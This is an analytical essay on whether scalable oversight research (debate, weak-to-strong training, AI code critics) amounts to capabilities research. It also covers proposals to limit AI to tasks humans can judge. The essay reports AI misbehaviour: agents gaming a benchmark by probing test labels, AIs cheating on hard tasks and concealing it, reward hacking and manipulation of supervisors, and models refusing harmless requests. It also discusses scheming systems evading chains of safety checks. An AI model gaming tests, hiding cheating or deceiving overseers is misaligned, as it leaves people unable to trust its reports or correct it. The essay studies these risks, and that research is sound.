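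There are other reasons to treat the 0.97 with caution. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test. Some also cheated. On mathematics, one told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. Others worked out the labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and recommend testing any such method on new data.

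In all three tasks, the student learned to judge work rather than produce it. A more accurate judge could improve other models, as the previous section explained, but these experiments did not measure that. A score of 1, normally the highest, means only that the student matched a model trained on correct labels. If a developer already has such labels, even a perfect weak-to-strong method would add little to performance. The method would increase capability mainly on tasks for which nobody has good labels, and Krueger objects to extending AI to such tasks.

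An average score can also hide failures that matter for safety. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined four ways of training a strong model from a weaker one, using data about helpful and harmful replies. The strong model could be confidently wrong exactly where the weak model had a blind spot. A strong model might therefore recover most of the performance gap and still handle a few dangerous requests badly, with no warning from the weak model.

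### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is negative when the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) claimed this for process supervision in mathematics. A judge that scored each step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one that scored only final answers. The judge only chose among finished solutions, and its scores were not used to train the solver. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning people can approve of. That argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure whether the method led to safer behaviour.

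*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) found a trade-off instead. The researchers trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. The solutions became easier to check, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. A developer using this method would give up some performance for better supervision. Such trade-offs would be unexpected if scalable oversight were only capabilities research under another name.

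Whether an oversight method reduces performance, and by how much, depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Kenton and colleagues' debate method beat a plain AI judge by 2.1 percentage points at the peak, but it did 2.6 points worse than training on the answer key. A developer who wants a better mathematics model and has an answer key would therefore have no reason to use debate. For a task without a key, debate might be the better choice for performance as well as safety. The performance case for oversight methods is strongest on tasks that people can't judge unaided, which are the tasks in dispute.

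*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to improve safety without losing performance, though it is not really an experiment in scalable oversight. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests, all of which already have public tests. For each failure, five agents proposed methods and trained a small model for about thirty minutes at a time. A separate program measured the results on several safety tests.

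The program also tested the model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that clearly made one of them worse. The best remaining methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had not seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and usually did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training can therefore make a model measurably safer without any obvious gain or loss in general capability.

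This does not show that the alignment tax was zero. The filter removed methods that visibly reduced capabilities, but it could miss small losses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities outside the three tests. They also collected thirty ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. Some of these ideas made the model safer but failed the capability check, which is direct evidence of a positive tax. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents had many attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about which group is better at finding methods with a low tax.

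In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared safety training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about sixty hours, it had raised the early version's score in an automated safety audit to 65% with only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The researchers rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested, because these changes can raise a safety score while making the model worse or the test less informative. They did not check whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

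These results are evidence against the idea that useful alignment work has to make models generally more capable. They are weaker evidence against the criticism of scalable oversight, because the agents worked on failures that existing tests could detect. Chen and colleagues contrast this work with research problems that are hard to supervise, and give scalable oversight as an example.

### Comparisons at equal compute

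Measuring how much scalable oversight adds to capability requires comparing it with ordinary uses of the same computing budget. A company that doesn't use debate could train for longer, use a larger judge, buy more human ratings or let the model make more attempts at each problem. If debate is compared with a plain judge that has fewer resources, the gain includes the benefit of additional computing as well as that of debate.

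Kenton and colleagues compared the highest accuracy each method reached, without holding compute equal. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. Using the compute saved by skipping debate to train longer with the same plain judge would not have been worthwhile, since that judge's results got worse over time. A larger judge might have been a good use of that compute, but the paper did not test whether one would have produced the same two-point gain.

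The trained checker's contribution is even harder to isolate in DeepSeekMath-V2. On the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each, or 4,096 assessments before the first revision, and it could then continue for up to sixteen rounds. Shao and colleagues show that more rounds of revision improve proofs, but they do not give the same budget to an otherwise identical model without the trained checker, so we cannot use a competition score to separate the checker's contribution from that of the underlying model and the large search. On their own set of 91 easier problems, the system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one attempt per proof, but their checker did the grading and the rival models had different training.

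*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a preliminary comparison that replaces the critic with a second independent adviser, so that both methods use the same amount of compute to generate answers. This is the right kind of control, but the experiment measures the accuracy of verdicts and does not extend to training. Gould and colleagues (2026) used selection among several attempts as a substitute for debate training that requires less compute. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould's team found that adding a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. If that held in full training, much of the performance benefit might be available without the parts of debate that require more compute.

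Testing whether debate improves safety requires a different control. If debate produces a model that is both more accurate and less prone to hacking, the model may hack less simply because it is more skilled. Researchers could stop training the debate model and the plain-judge model when they solve equally many problems, then test both for deception and attempts to manipulate their supervisors. None of the experiments described here does this. Kenton and colleagues leave deception and scheming to future work, and they measure hacking by how closely the judge's verdicts match the answer key.

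The experiments also don't show whether training a model on human judgments of debates improves it. Debate helped people in Carro and colleagues' study, but no one trained a model on their verdicts. The debate training that raised accuracy used an AI judge and mathematics problems with known answers. An experiment would come much closer to the case Krueger had in mind if it used human judges, a task they could not reliably assess alone, and an expensive expert check at the end. If debate then beat a larger judge or more human ratings at the same total cost, measured performance, as well as the kind of task involved, would support his claim that the work is mostly capabilities research.

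## What counts as capabilities research

People in this dispute use several tests for whether work counts as capabilities research, and the tests can give different results for the same work. A gain in performance doesn't settle the question by itself. An AI critic that finds errors in code is a useful case for comparing the tests, because developers already rely on such a critic.

### One skill with two uses

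OpenAI's code reviewer is a successor to the critics that McAleese and colleagues built. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that examines a proposed change alongside the rest of the codebase, runs code and comments on mistakes. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz presented the tool in a talk as scalable oversight in practice.

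OpenAI also uses automated checks to train the models that write code. Trębacz and colleagues keep these checks separate from the reviewer that programmers see. A check used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. Programmers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team let theirs miss some bugs. Research on finding errors can therefore improve the model that writes the code, help people catch its bad code, or both.

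### What the researcher intends

The simplest test comes from a commenter on Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024), a forum post on how to classify AI research. Under this test, work counts as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI aligned, and as capabilities research if its main goal is to make AI more capable. OpenAI's reviewer counts as safety work if its makers are, as they say, worried about severe bugs in AI-written code, whether accidental or intentional. DeepSeek's proof checker works in much the same way, but its makers wanted better mathematics, so it counts as capabilities research.

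Ngo objected that a company could train a leading model to study its alignment, and this test would count the training run as alignment research. Readers would also have to investigate an author's motives before classifying a paper. The commenter answered that people usually state their motives, and that a researcher can judge her own motives more easily than the long-term effects of her work. The commenter was giving career advice, and the answer is fair for that purpose. But critics of scalable oversight are making a claim about its effects, which researchers can't rebut by showing that their intentions are good.

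### Ability and inclination

Bowman and colleagues' definition of capability, described earlier, gives a more testable distinction. Suppose a coding model leaves a security hole in one program out of ten. If training on a few hundred secure programs removes the holes, the model could already write safe code, and a critic that removes them draws out an existing ability, which counts as better alignment. If removing the holes takes far more training, the critic has probably helped teach the model something new.

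Krueger's 2026 essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, which had learned only to predict text and did not follow instructions. To translate "Apple" into French, a user could type a list of fruits with their French names, end it with "Apple", and expect the model to add "Pomme". Alignment techniques later turned this kind of model into a product that people could use without such tricks.

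The example also shows why the distinction may not reassure critics. Many more people could use the model after that training, even if it had gained no new ability. The distinction is also hard to apply to the training loop, which strengthens answers that a model already sometimes gives. Almost any gain from the loop, including the rise from 40% to 92% in the earlier worked example, could be described as drawing out an existing ability. Bowman and colleagues allow only a "small or moderate" intervention, but how much training counts as moderate is open to argument.

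A related test separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them as different things to assess. Krueger similarly writes that alignment concerns only what an AI wants, since an AI can also fail because it doesn't know how to do the task.

A coding model may leave a security hole in a program because it doesn't understand the attack, which is a lack of ability, or it may know about the hole and hand over the program anyway, which is a bad inclination. Something like the second case already happens. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AIs working on very difficult tasks quite commonly cheat and don't make this clear in their output. A critic that exposes cheating gives developers a way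 to train against it. But its reports may not distinguish honest mistakes from concealed ones, so training on them could improve skill and honesty in unknown proportions.

Krueger also separates alignment from assurance, the problem of finding out whether an AI is trustworthy. A reviewer that only inspects finished code is an assurance tool. It changes neither the abilities nor the aims of the model that wrote the code.

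### Ngo's spectrum

Ngo thinks the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" work well for describing AI systems but not for describing research. The effects of good research are hard to predict, and he gives scalable oversight as an example. Its techniques can catch misbehaviour, but they will probably also become important for producing training data once people can no longer label AI outputs correctly. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow area, so Ngo would call it neither alignment nor capabilities research.

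He proposes sorting research by two other features. One is how much it focuses on rare, severe failures instead of average performance. The other is whether it tries to make systems work, explain their behaviour, or explain the cognition behind that behaviour.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
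| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left of this table and alignment research as work near the bottom right. He places scalable oversight exactly in the middle, though he admits his placements are subjective. OpenAI's reviewer probably belongs above and to the left of the middle, because engineers tuned it to be useful on everyday code. A critic designed to catch a model that hides one backdoor in ten thousand programs would belong further right.

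According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the difference matters because mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. In alignment research, a score of 99.9% is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. The reviewer's 52.7% is good evidence that programmers find it useful, but almost no evidence about deliberate sabotage.

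One reply to Ngo recast both of his axes and added two more. Its author favours research that explains underlying mechanisms over research that records trends, and methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable over methods that developers repair after each failure. The two new axes are whether the work studies the people an AI must serve as well as the AI, and whether its claims are mathematically precise. A code critic does badly on most of these axes, while experiments on how people judge debates at least study the human side.

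The same author would once have also preferred research that nobody can apply yet, reasoning that the dangerous parts of a machine are best added last. A code critic does not meet that criterion, because it can be applied now. The author now thinks there may be too little time to insist on such research.

These axes help in choosing research, but they do not measure how much the research increases capabilities. For example, a critic trained to find the rarest and worst bugs might also improve a coding model more than an ordinary critic would.

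### Correlation with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. The group, led from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used the title as a name for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

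They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when they are identical and −100% when one reverses the other. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

Researchers often use two of the question sets in the study, GPQA and QuALITY, for scalable oversight experiments. Scores on GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, had a 77.7% correlation with general ability. For QuALITY, which contains questions about long passages, the correlation was 88.8%. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study also behaved like tests of general ability. Some tests of inclination behaved very differently. On sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%,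 meaning that more capable models tended to do this more.

Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", but their figures don't establish this. A model's GPQA score measures how well the model answers the questions itself, not oversight. In an oversight experiment, researchers can use the same questions to measure how much a weak judge improves with help. A correlation across models also shows only that capable models score well, not that debate or any other method makes a given model more capable.

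Ren and colleagues considered the obvious remedy of holding the model constant when testing a safety method, but argued that such norms have historically been weak. Researchers studying robustness to corrupted data once had measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. This history is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises a high GPQA score as progress on safety, but a much weaker reason to call debate capabilities research.

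Ranking today's models by how many bugs they find would probably give much the same order as ranking them by general ability. OpenAI's reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues expect them to improve in parallel. A better measure of oversight might compare how often authors make a change after the reviewer comments on human-written code and on model-written code. They did so after 53% of its comments on code written by people and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the model. If that gap widened, the model might be getting past its own reviewer, even while the reviewer found more bugs overall. The gap is only a rough signal, since the two kinds of code may differ in other ways.

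Ren and colleagues recommend designing measures that separate safety from general ability. Their own results include one, calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are and depends on both calibration and accuracy.

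The figures in *Safetywashing* are out of date, because they come from models such as Llama 3 70B, but the method has new uses. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with general capabilities is below a threshold. The fund would need a correlation for each project, whereas Ren and colleagues calculated correlations for benchmarks, so a team developing a code critic might pass or fail depending on which benchmark it chose.

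### Safety gained against capability gained

A project can add capability and still be worth doing if it adds enough safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* models this tradeoff mathematically. The fund can tolerate a higher correlation if a project yields more safety for each unit of capability that leaks out or if deployment is far off, but it can tolerate less if much safety work remains.

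Research can improve safety more per unit of added capability than ordinary development does and still increase total risk. Suppose ordinary development raises the share of programs that work by one percentage point and removes one dangerous flaw per thousand programs, while a critic raises that share by two points and removes five flaws. The critic removes 2.5 flaws per point, compared with one for ordinary development, so it shifts progress towards safety. But if each added point creates as much danger as three flaws, the critic adds the equivalent of six flaws while removing five.

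The ratio also depends on timing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) defines capabilities research as work that produces stronger models and tests improved techniques, and safety research as work that lowers the chance that the resulting systems do harm. In its model, safety knowledge scales down every later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects against more of them. The same critic could have a better ratio if developers built it before the most dangerous systems existed.

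A ratio also requires adding up very different harms. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested dropping the two labels and judging research by its effect on each risk, with scalable oversight as the main example. More accurate feedback makes an AI less likely to learn goals that conflict with people's, but it also makes AI more commercially viable, which could bring forward misuse, arms races and deception by AI systems. The contributor called the calculation "quite complicated" and did not attempt it.

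The code critic should make accidental bugs rarer. It should also make hidden sabotage harder, provided that it isn't cooperating with the model that wrote the code. Misuse could go either way, because people can use a tool for finding security holes to repair their own software or to attack someone else's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that whether alignment work increases misuse is an empirical question, and asks that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of it. Considering these effects separately gives a funder or a laboratory more to act on than either label does, but it cannot give critics of the research a yes-or-no answer.

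### Capability gains as a safety benefit

Under every test so far except intention, added capability is a drawback, or at least a sign that the work is not really about safety. Greenblatt argues that safety itself requires some gains in capability. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), he considers a future in which people hand nearly all work on AI risk to AI systems. Those systems would need good judgement in areas where nobody can easily check the results, such as strategy, philosophical questions and anticipating new safety problems. Companies may not prioritise these abilities.

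Greenblatt's case depends on which abilities AIs gain first. If they become good at safety research early, people can hand the work to relatively weak systems, which are less likely to be secretly misaligned. If conceptual work remains a bottleneck, people may have to wait for systems with much stronger general reasoning, which makes hidden misalignment more likely. An early handover would also leave more time before other dangers arrive. He therefore counts only improvement at safety research relative to general capability. He is wary of making AI more useful in general, which he says would clearly speed up AI progress.

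By this standard a code critic is a poor candidate, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to build one and people can check much of its work by running the code. A critic that found errors in arguments about AI safety would be closer to what Greenblatt wants. Keeping the improvement selective is difficult, since an AI that got better at reasoning about strategy for its supervisors could also use that skill against them. In this argument, Greenblatt mostly assumes that people have used other methods to deal with scheming, in which an AI secretly works against them.

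*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which David Krueger co-wrote, has the opposite emphasis. It describes alignment as dependent on context, because a request that is acceptable in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by posing as students. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. Developers can pursue such limits by filtering training data, altering the trained model or blocking its inputs, outputs and actions.

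Siddiqui and colleagues want separate limits on a model's abilities as a backstop for when alignment fails, even though a perfectly aligned model would refuse harmful requests anyway. Others doubt that developers can remove dangerous knowledge without damaging general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that many methods only suppress an ability, and that a model may reconstruct removed knowledge from harmless facts. They still think it worthwhile to make an attack too difficult for most attackers.

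They also conjecture that capability control, not alignment, causes most of the alignment tax. If so, a critic that improves performance might be doing what we would expect of alignment work. Their main evidence is that models often refuse harmless requests because of their safeguards, which is suggestive but doesn't measure how much of the tax comes from capability control.

Selective improvement and capability control can coexist when they target different abilities. A developer could make an AI better at philosophy and still bar it from helping with pathogens. They conflict when the same ability is both useful and dangerous, such as finding bugs. A rule against writing working attacks would limit misuse of an AI that reviews code, but the AI sometimes needs to write one to prove that a security hole is real.

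### Where the critics' claim holds

The claim that scalable oversight is mostly capabilities research comes out differently under each test, even for the single case of a code critic.

| Test | Is work on the code critic capabilities research? |
|---|---|
| Intention | No, if its makers mainly want safety |
| New or existing ability | No, if the coding model could already write sound code; yes, if the critic helps teach it to |
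| Ability or inclination | Partly: yes for honest mistakes, no for concealed ones |
| Ngo's spectrum | A matter of degree, near the middle |
| Correlation with general scores | Probably yes, if the measure is bugs found |
| Safety gained per unit of capability | A matter of degree, and nobody has measured it |
| Tasks the work makes possible | Yes, if it extends AI to code that people could not judge without it |

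The last row is Krueger's own test from 2023, and it depends on his proposed limit to tasks people can judge.

Krueger's essay warns that the label "alignment" is ambiguous too. It can mean that an AI follows instructions, that it shares a person's values, or that humanity is safe from it, and he thinks these confusions all make the situation look better than it is. A code critic could help a model follow instructions reliably without settling whether anyone should trust the model to run a company. Neither the label "alignment research" nor a higher score shows whether the work reduces or increases the risk of catastrophe.

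## The proposal to keep AI to tasks people can judge

Krueger's case against scalable oversight rests on his proposal that developers agree to keep AI to tasks people can judge, either unaided or with conventional tools. An AI assistant that does much of the interpreting for the judge does not count as a conventional tool. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* notes that supporters of the research often argue for it using the example of an AI chief executive, which Krueger thinks nobody should aim to build.

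### What the limit would rule out

Suppose a retailer asks an AI whether to close forty shops and sell online instead. The directors can read its reasons, but they may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one that sounds plausible. They could wait to see whether the plan makes money, but such results arrive slowly and, as Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, there are few of them to train an AI on. The same AI could add up each shop's sales or draft a letter to the landlords, and a manager could check either in an afternoon. Krueger's limit would allow those tasks and leave the decision about closing the shops to the directors.

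A drawback of the limit is that directors who turn down every plan they can't assess will turn down some excellent ones. One commenter on Krueger's post thought people should aim for AI chief executives, or at least for safety methods that would work in an AI with that kind of skill. The commenter added that Krueger's alternative also looks like capabilities research, because training methods that learn more from each human judgement would help with almost any AI. The commenter was willing to accept some gain in capability in order to do safety research at all.

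Krueger largely agreed. He still wanted researchers to do less ambitious things properly, instead of attempting the most ambitious things they can and treating safety as secondary. But his own programme would also raise performance, so he can object to scalable oversight only because of the new tasks it makes possible.

The limit is also hard to locate, because people can feel competent and be wrong. The hurried rater of lease summaries probably felt competent. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two problems with supervising a task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what a research paper implies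 can be both fuzzy and hard to supervise. If developers set the limit by how confident people feel, they will let in some tasks that people systematically misjudge. To set it by accuracy, they would need an expert's verdict on a sample of each task.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* expects that people can judge a few cases at great expense. Whether such a task falls within the limit also depends, then, on how much checking the developer will pay for. People can also improve on a single judge without any AI. *My use of the phrase super human feedback* applies that phrase to methods meant to outperform one unaided person at giving feedback, and mentions a team of people as a simple example. A panel of ten accountants would qualify, and Krueger would presumably not object to it, since his objection is to relying on AI for the judging.

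### Limiting the model or limiting its job

In the longest comment under Krueger's post, a reader argued that Krueger had put the limit in the wrong place, because the danger comes much more from a model's competence than from the job people give it. A model able to run a company might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training while having other aims. Employing it as a clerk would not make it less capable. The reader thought norms should instead stop developers from creating systems smart enough to take over the world.

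The commenter also considered what could happen if people kept enlarging models but could train them only on results they can measure in the world. A company might use quarterly profit to score an AI in charge of the forty shops. The AI could raise profit by running the shops well, but it could also put off repairs or record next quarter's sales early. Without better oversight, the people training it would see the profit but not how the AI raised it. The commenter expected catastrophic reward hacking or deception as models became better at predicting and manipulating such measurements.

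The commenter thinks that keeping ever larger models from acting at all would not be safe either. Anyone who later fine-tuned one could cause a catastrophe, and so could a small quirk in its behaviour. If people have models that capable, they will probably want some well-aligned ones doing complex work to help them survive.

That warning is fair for a limit that only some developers follow, but it does not describe what Krueger proposed. If every developer kept to tasks that people can judge, no company would be training an AI on the profits of forty shops. The problem arises if safety researchers give up scalable oversight while companies continue with ambitious tasks. The commenter did not object to a consensus against using models for complicated things, but called it counterproductive to discourage alignment work on complex tasks for the sake of that consensus.

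Some people today support something like the half-working case. Bowkis and colleagues doubt the suggestion that developers can keep training models on a widening range of tasks with mostly checkable results, and that the skills will carry over to tasks nobody can check well. Models already write well, but this tells us little about tasks where the feedback is wrong, because people can judge writing and have given models reliable feedback on it.

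The commenter also thought it very plausible that making models of a fixed size more useful would reduce the risk of deception, presumably because developers would have less need for bigger ones. But useful models also earn money, which a company can spend on a bigger model. The comment offers no evidence about which effect is larger.

Krueger replied that the two limits don't compete, because both would succeed if people were worried enough about the risk and coordinated well enough to act on it. A world that adopts one will therefore probably adopt the other. This is a reasonable point about the long run, but it is less help to a campaigner who can make only one main demand, and the commenter was arguing about which demand should come first. A company could also accept one limit without the other, for example by agreeing to train no larger models while still putting its existing ones in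 charge of shops.

### From answering questions to acting

Krueger also thought the commenter had understated how much the training method matters. He wrote that if developers avoid reinforcement learning and other methods that seem designed to produce agents, and don't score models on agentic tasks, they probably won't get agents for a long time, if ever. He was suggesting that a large model might stay fairly safe if people trained it only for modest work.

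Another commenter answered with a thought experiment about an AI that only answers questions, but does so perfectly. A programmer connects it to software that can change prices or send orders. The software queries the AI for the action that would best achieve some goal, takes that action, records the result and repeats the process. With the forty shops, it might query the AI every hour for the price change that would raise profit most, then make that change. The AI still only answers questions, but the AI and the software together behave as an agent.

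Krueger said he had meant to include such constructions among the methods to avoid. The commenter replied that what matters is how soon agents exist, and that someone will build them even if a careful developer does not. Krueger wrote that the careful developer would go without agents for a long time, but that someone else would have them. This concession means that one developer's restraint does little to keep agents out of the world, so the proposal depends on the broad agreement he asked for at the start.

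The thought experiment also suggests a way around a limit on tasks. A company could divide a chief executive's job into thousands of small questions that a manager feels able to judge. The manager approves a price, then a letter, then a sales forecast, none of which looks too ambitious. After a year, the AI may in effect have chosen the company's strategy. A workable limit would therefore have to cover the combined effect of many small answers, which is much harder for a person to judge than any one of them.

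### Requiring two approvals

Krueger did see a use for AI-assisted judging within his limit. He suggested releasing a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help, which he called robustness amplification. The benefit depends on whether the two processes make the same mistakes. Suppose unaided reviewers miss 20% of unsafe systems and AI-assisted reviewers miss 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss 2% (0.2 × 0.1). If the unaided reviewers miss half of the systems that the assisted reviewers miss, both miss 5%. If they miss all of them, both miss 10%, and the unaided review adds nothing.

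Requiring a second approval also blocks more safe systems. If each process wrongly rejects 10% of them, and these errors are independent, both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The developer then loses 19% of its safe systems instead of 10%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Required approval | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems released | Unsafe share of releases |
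|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers only | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| AI-assisted reviewers only | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Both, with independent misses | 2 | 729 | 0.3% |
| Both, with the assisted reviewers' misses all shared | 10 | 729 | 1.4% |

In the last row, wrongful rejections are still independent. The unaided review blocks 81 additional safe systems and no additional unsafe ones, so a slightly larger share of released systems is unsafe than with assisted review alone.

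The reason assisted reviewers go wrong determines which of the last two rows is closer to reality. If the AI assistant talks them into approving a bad system, unassisted reviewers could still object, provided they are different people or review the system first. If people can't see the flaw and the assistant doesn't mention it, both reviews will pass the system. There is some reason to expect many failures of the second kind. As Bowkis and colleagues argue about AI research, training on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

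Robustness amplification also can't let a developer go far beyond Krueger's limit. Directors who can't assess a plan for forty shops might approve whatever reads well, and then their unaided approval adds no protection. If they instead reject everything they don't understand, the developer will deploy nothing.

### Whether the argument for safety is circular

Using an AI assistant in the second review raises Krueger's worry about circularity again. He compared the argument for safety to a proof by induction that lacks its base case. In a complete proof by induction, a mathematician shows that a claim holds for the first case, called the base case, and that if it holds for any case, it also holds for the next. For AI, the base case would be a first assistant that people have good reason to trust without relying on another AI. In 2023, Krueger did not think anyone knew how to build one.

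The reasoning isn't strictly circular if each system helps to check only later ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan, in which Agent 0 helps researchers gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. The plan's supporters hope that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor if the successor is only slightly stronger. The plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming, which people have to establish themselves.

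Krueger's own programme might help them do it. People can directly test an assistant that performs only tasks they can judge, and pointing out a flaw in a piece of code is often such a task. Much of the early work is therefore the same whether people want to stop there or go on to Agent 1. Bowkis and colleagues also note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A candidate for Agent 0 would therefore be easier to examine now than after models stop doing this.

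Later steps can go wrong even if the start is sound. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60% (0.95^10). Bowkis and colleagues focus on these later steps. They argue that, even assuming no agent is sabotaging the research, researchers could become confident that a badly misaligned system is safe.

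### Alignment research as a task that is hard to judge

The agents in this plan do alignment research, so the plan depends on how well people can judge that research. In his February 2023 talk, Leike claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that July, he divided the work into two kinds. One resembles ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The other includes large questions such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. His claim that checking is easier is more plausible for the first kind than for the second.

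Bowkis and colleagues explain why the second kind is so difficult. Researchers must ultimately estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They can't check that estimate by giving the agent real power and watching, since a mistake could be catastrophic. Instead, they have to use tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, for example, and then decide how much these reveal about the agent. Making a model more capable is usually easier, because researchers can run a benchmark, change the training and run it again.

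Researchers also have to combine many findings that may share a weakness. Suppose they start with even odds that an agent is scheming, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one study, and the probability would still be about a third. The overall estimate could then be wrong by a factor of several hundred even if no single study contains an error.

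Human researchers have these problems too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, partly because agents can produce far more of it than people have time to read, and partly because the errors may not resemble human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so let the model under study know it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons for this, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written alignment research compared with human work.

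Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he also sees many ways to fail. He points out that people can judge work by examining it or by examining how it was produced. A manager may be able to find an employee's honest programming errors but not deliberately hidden bugs. If she also has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any, she can reasonably rely on the code. Similarly, people could study how an AI behaves on tasks they can grade, look inside it for signs of deception, and use what they learn to decide how far to trust it on tasks they can't grade. They would then have some evidence of an assistant's safety that doesn't come from another assistant.

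He also proposes that AI systems first automate research that experiments can test, which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge biology or physics. The systems would then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge the rest, which he calls conceptual research because people can assess it only by thinking and arguing. He sees no paradox in developers building an AI that can do conceptual alignment research without first doing much of it themselves, just as they might build an AI physicist without doing much physics.

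Some of the experiments Carlsmith suggests would test scalable oversight quite directly. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people do better. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let a large team of untrained online workers assess new string theory, however finely someone divided the task. He expects less trouble at the level he is aiming for, which is research as good as that of the best human experts.

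Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how far experiments can replace judgement. Bowkis and colleagues find judgement calls even in routine testing, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Carlsmith concedes that any case for calling an AI safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher at the level of the best experts without major conceptual advances. They would still have to judge the much stronger systems at the far end of the chain.

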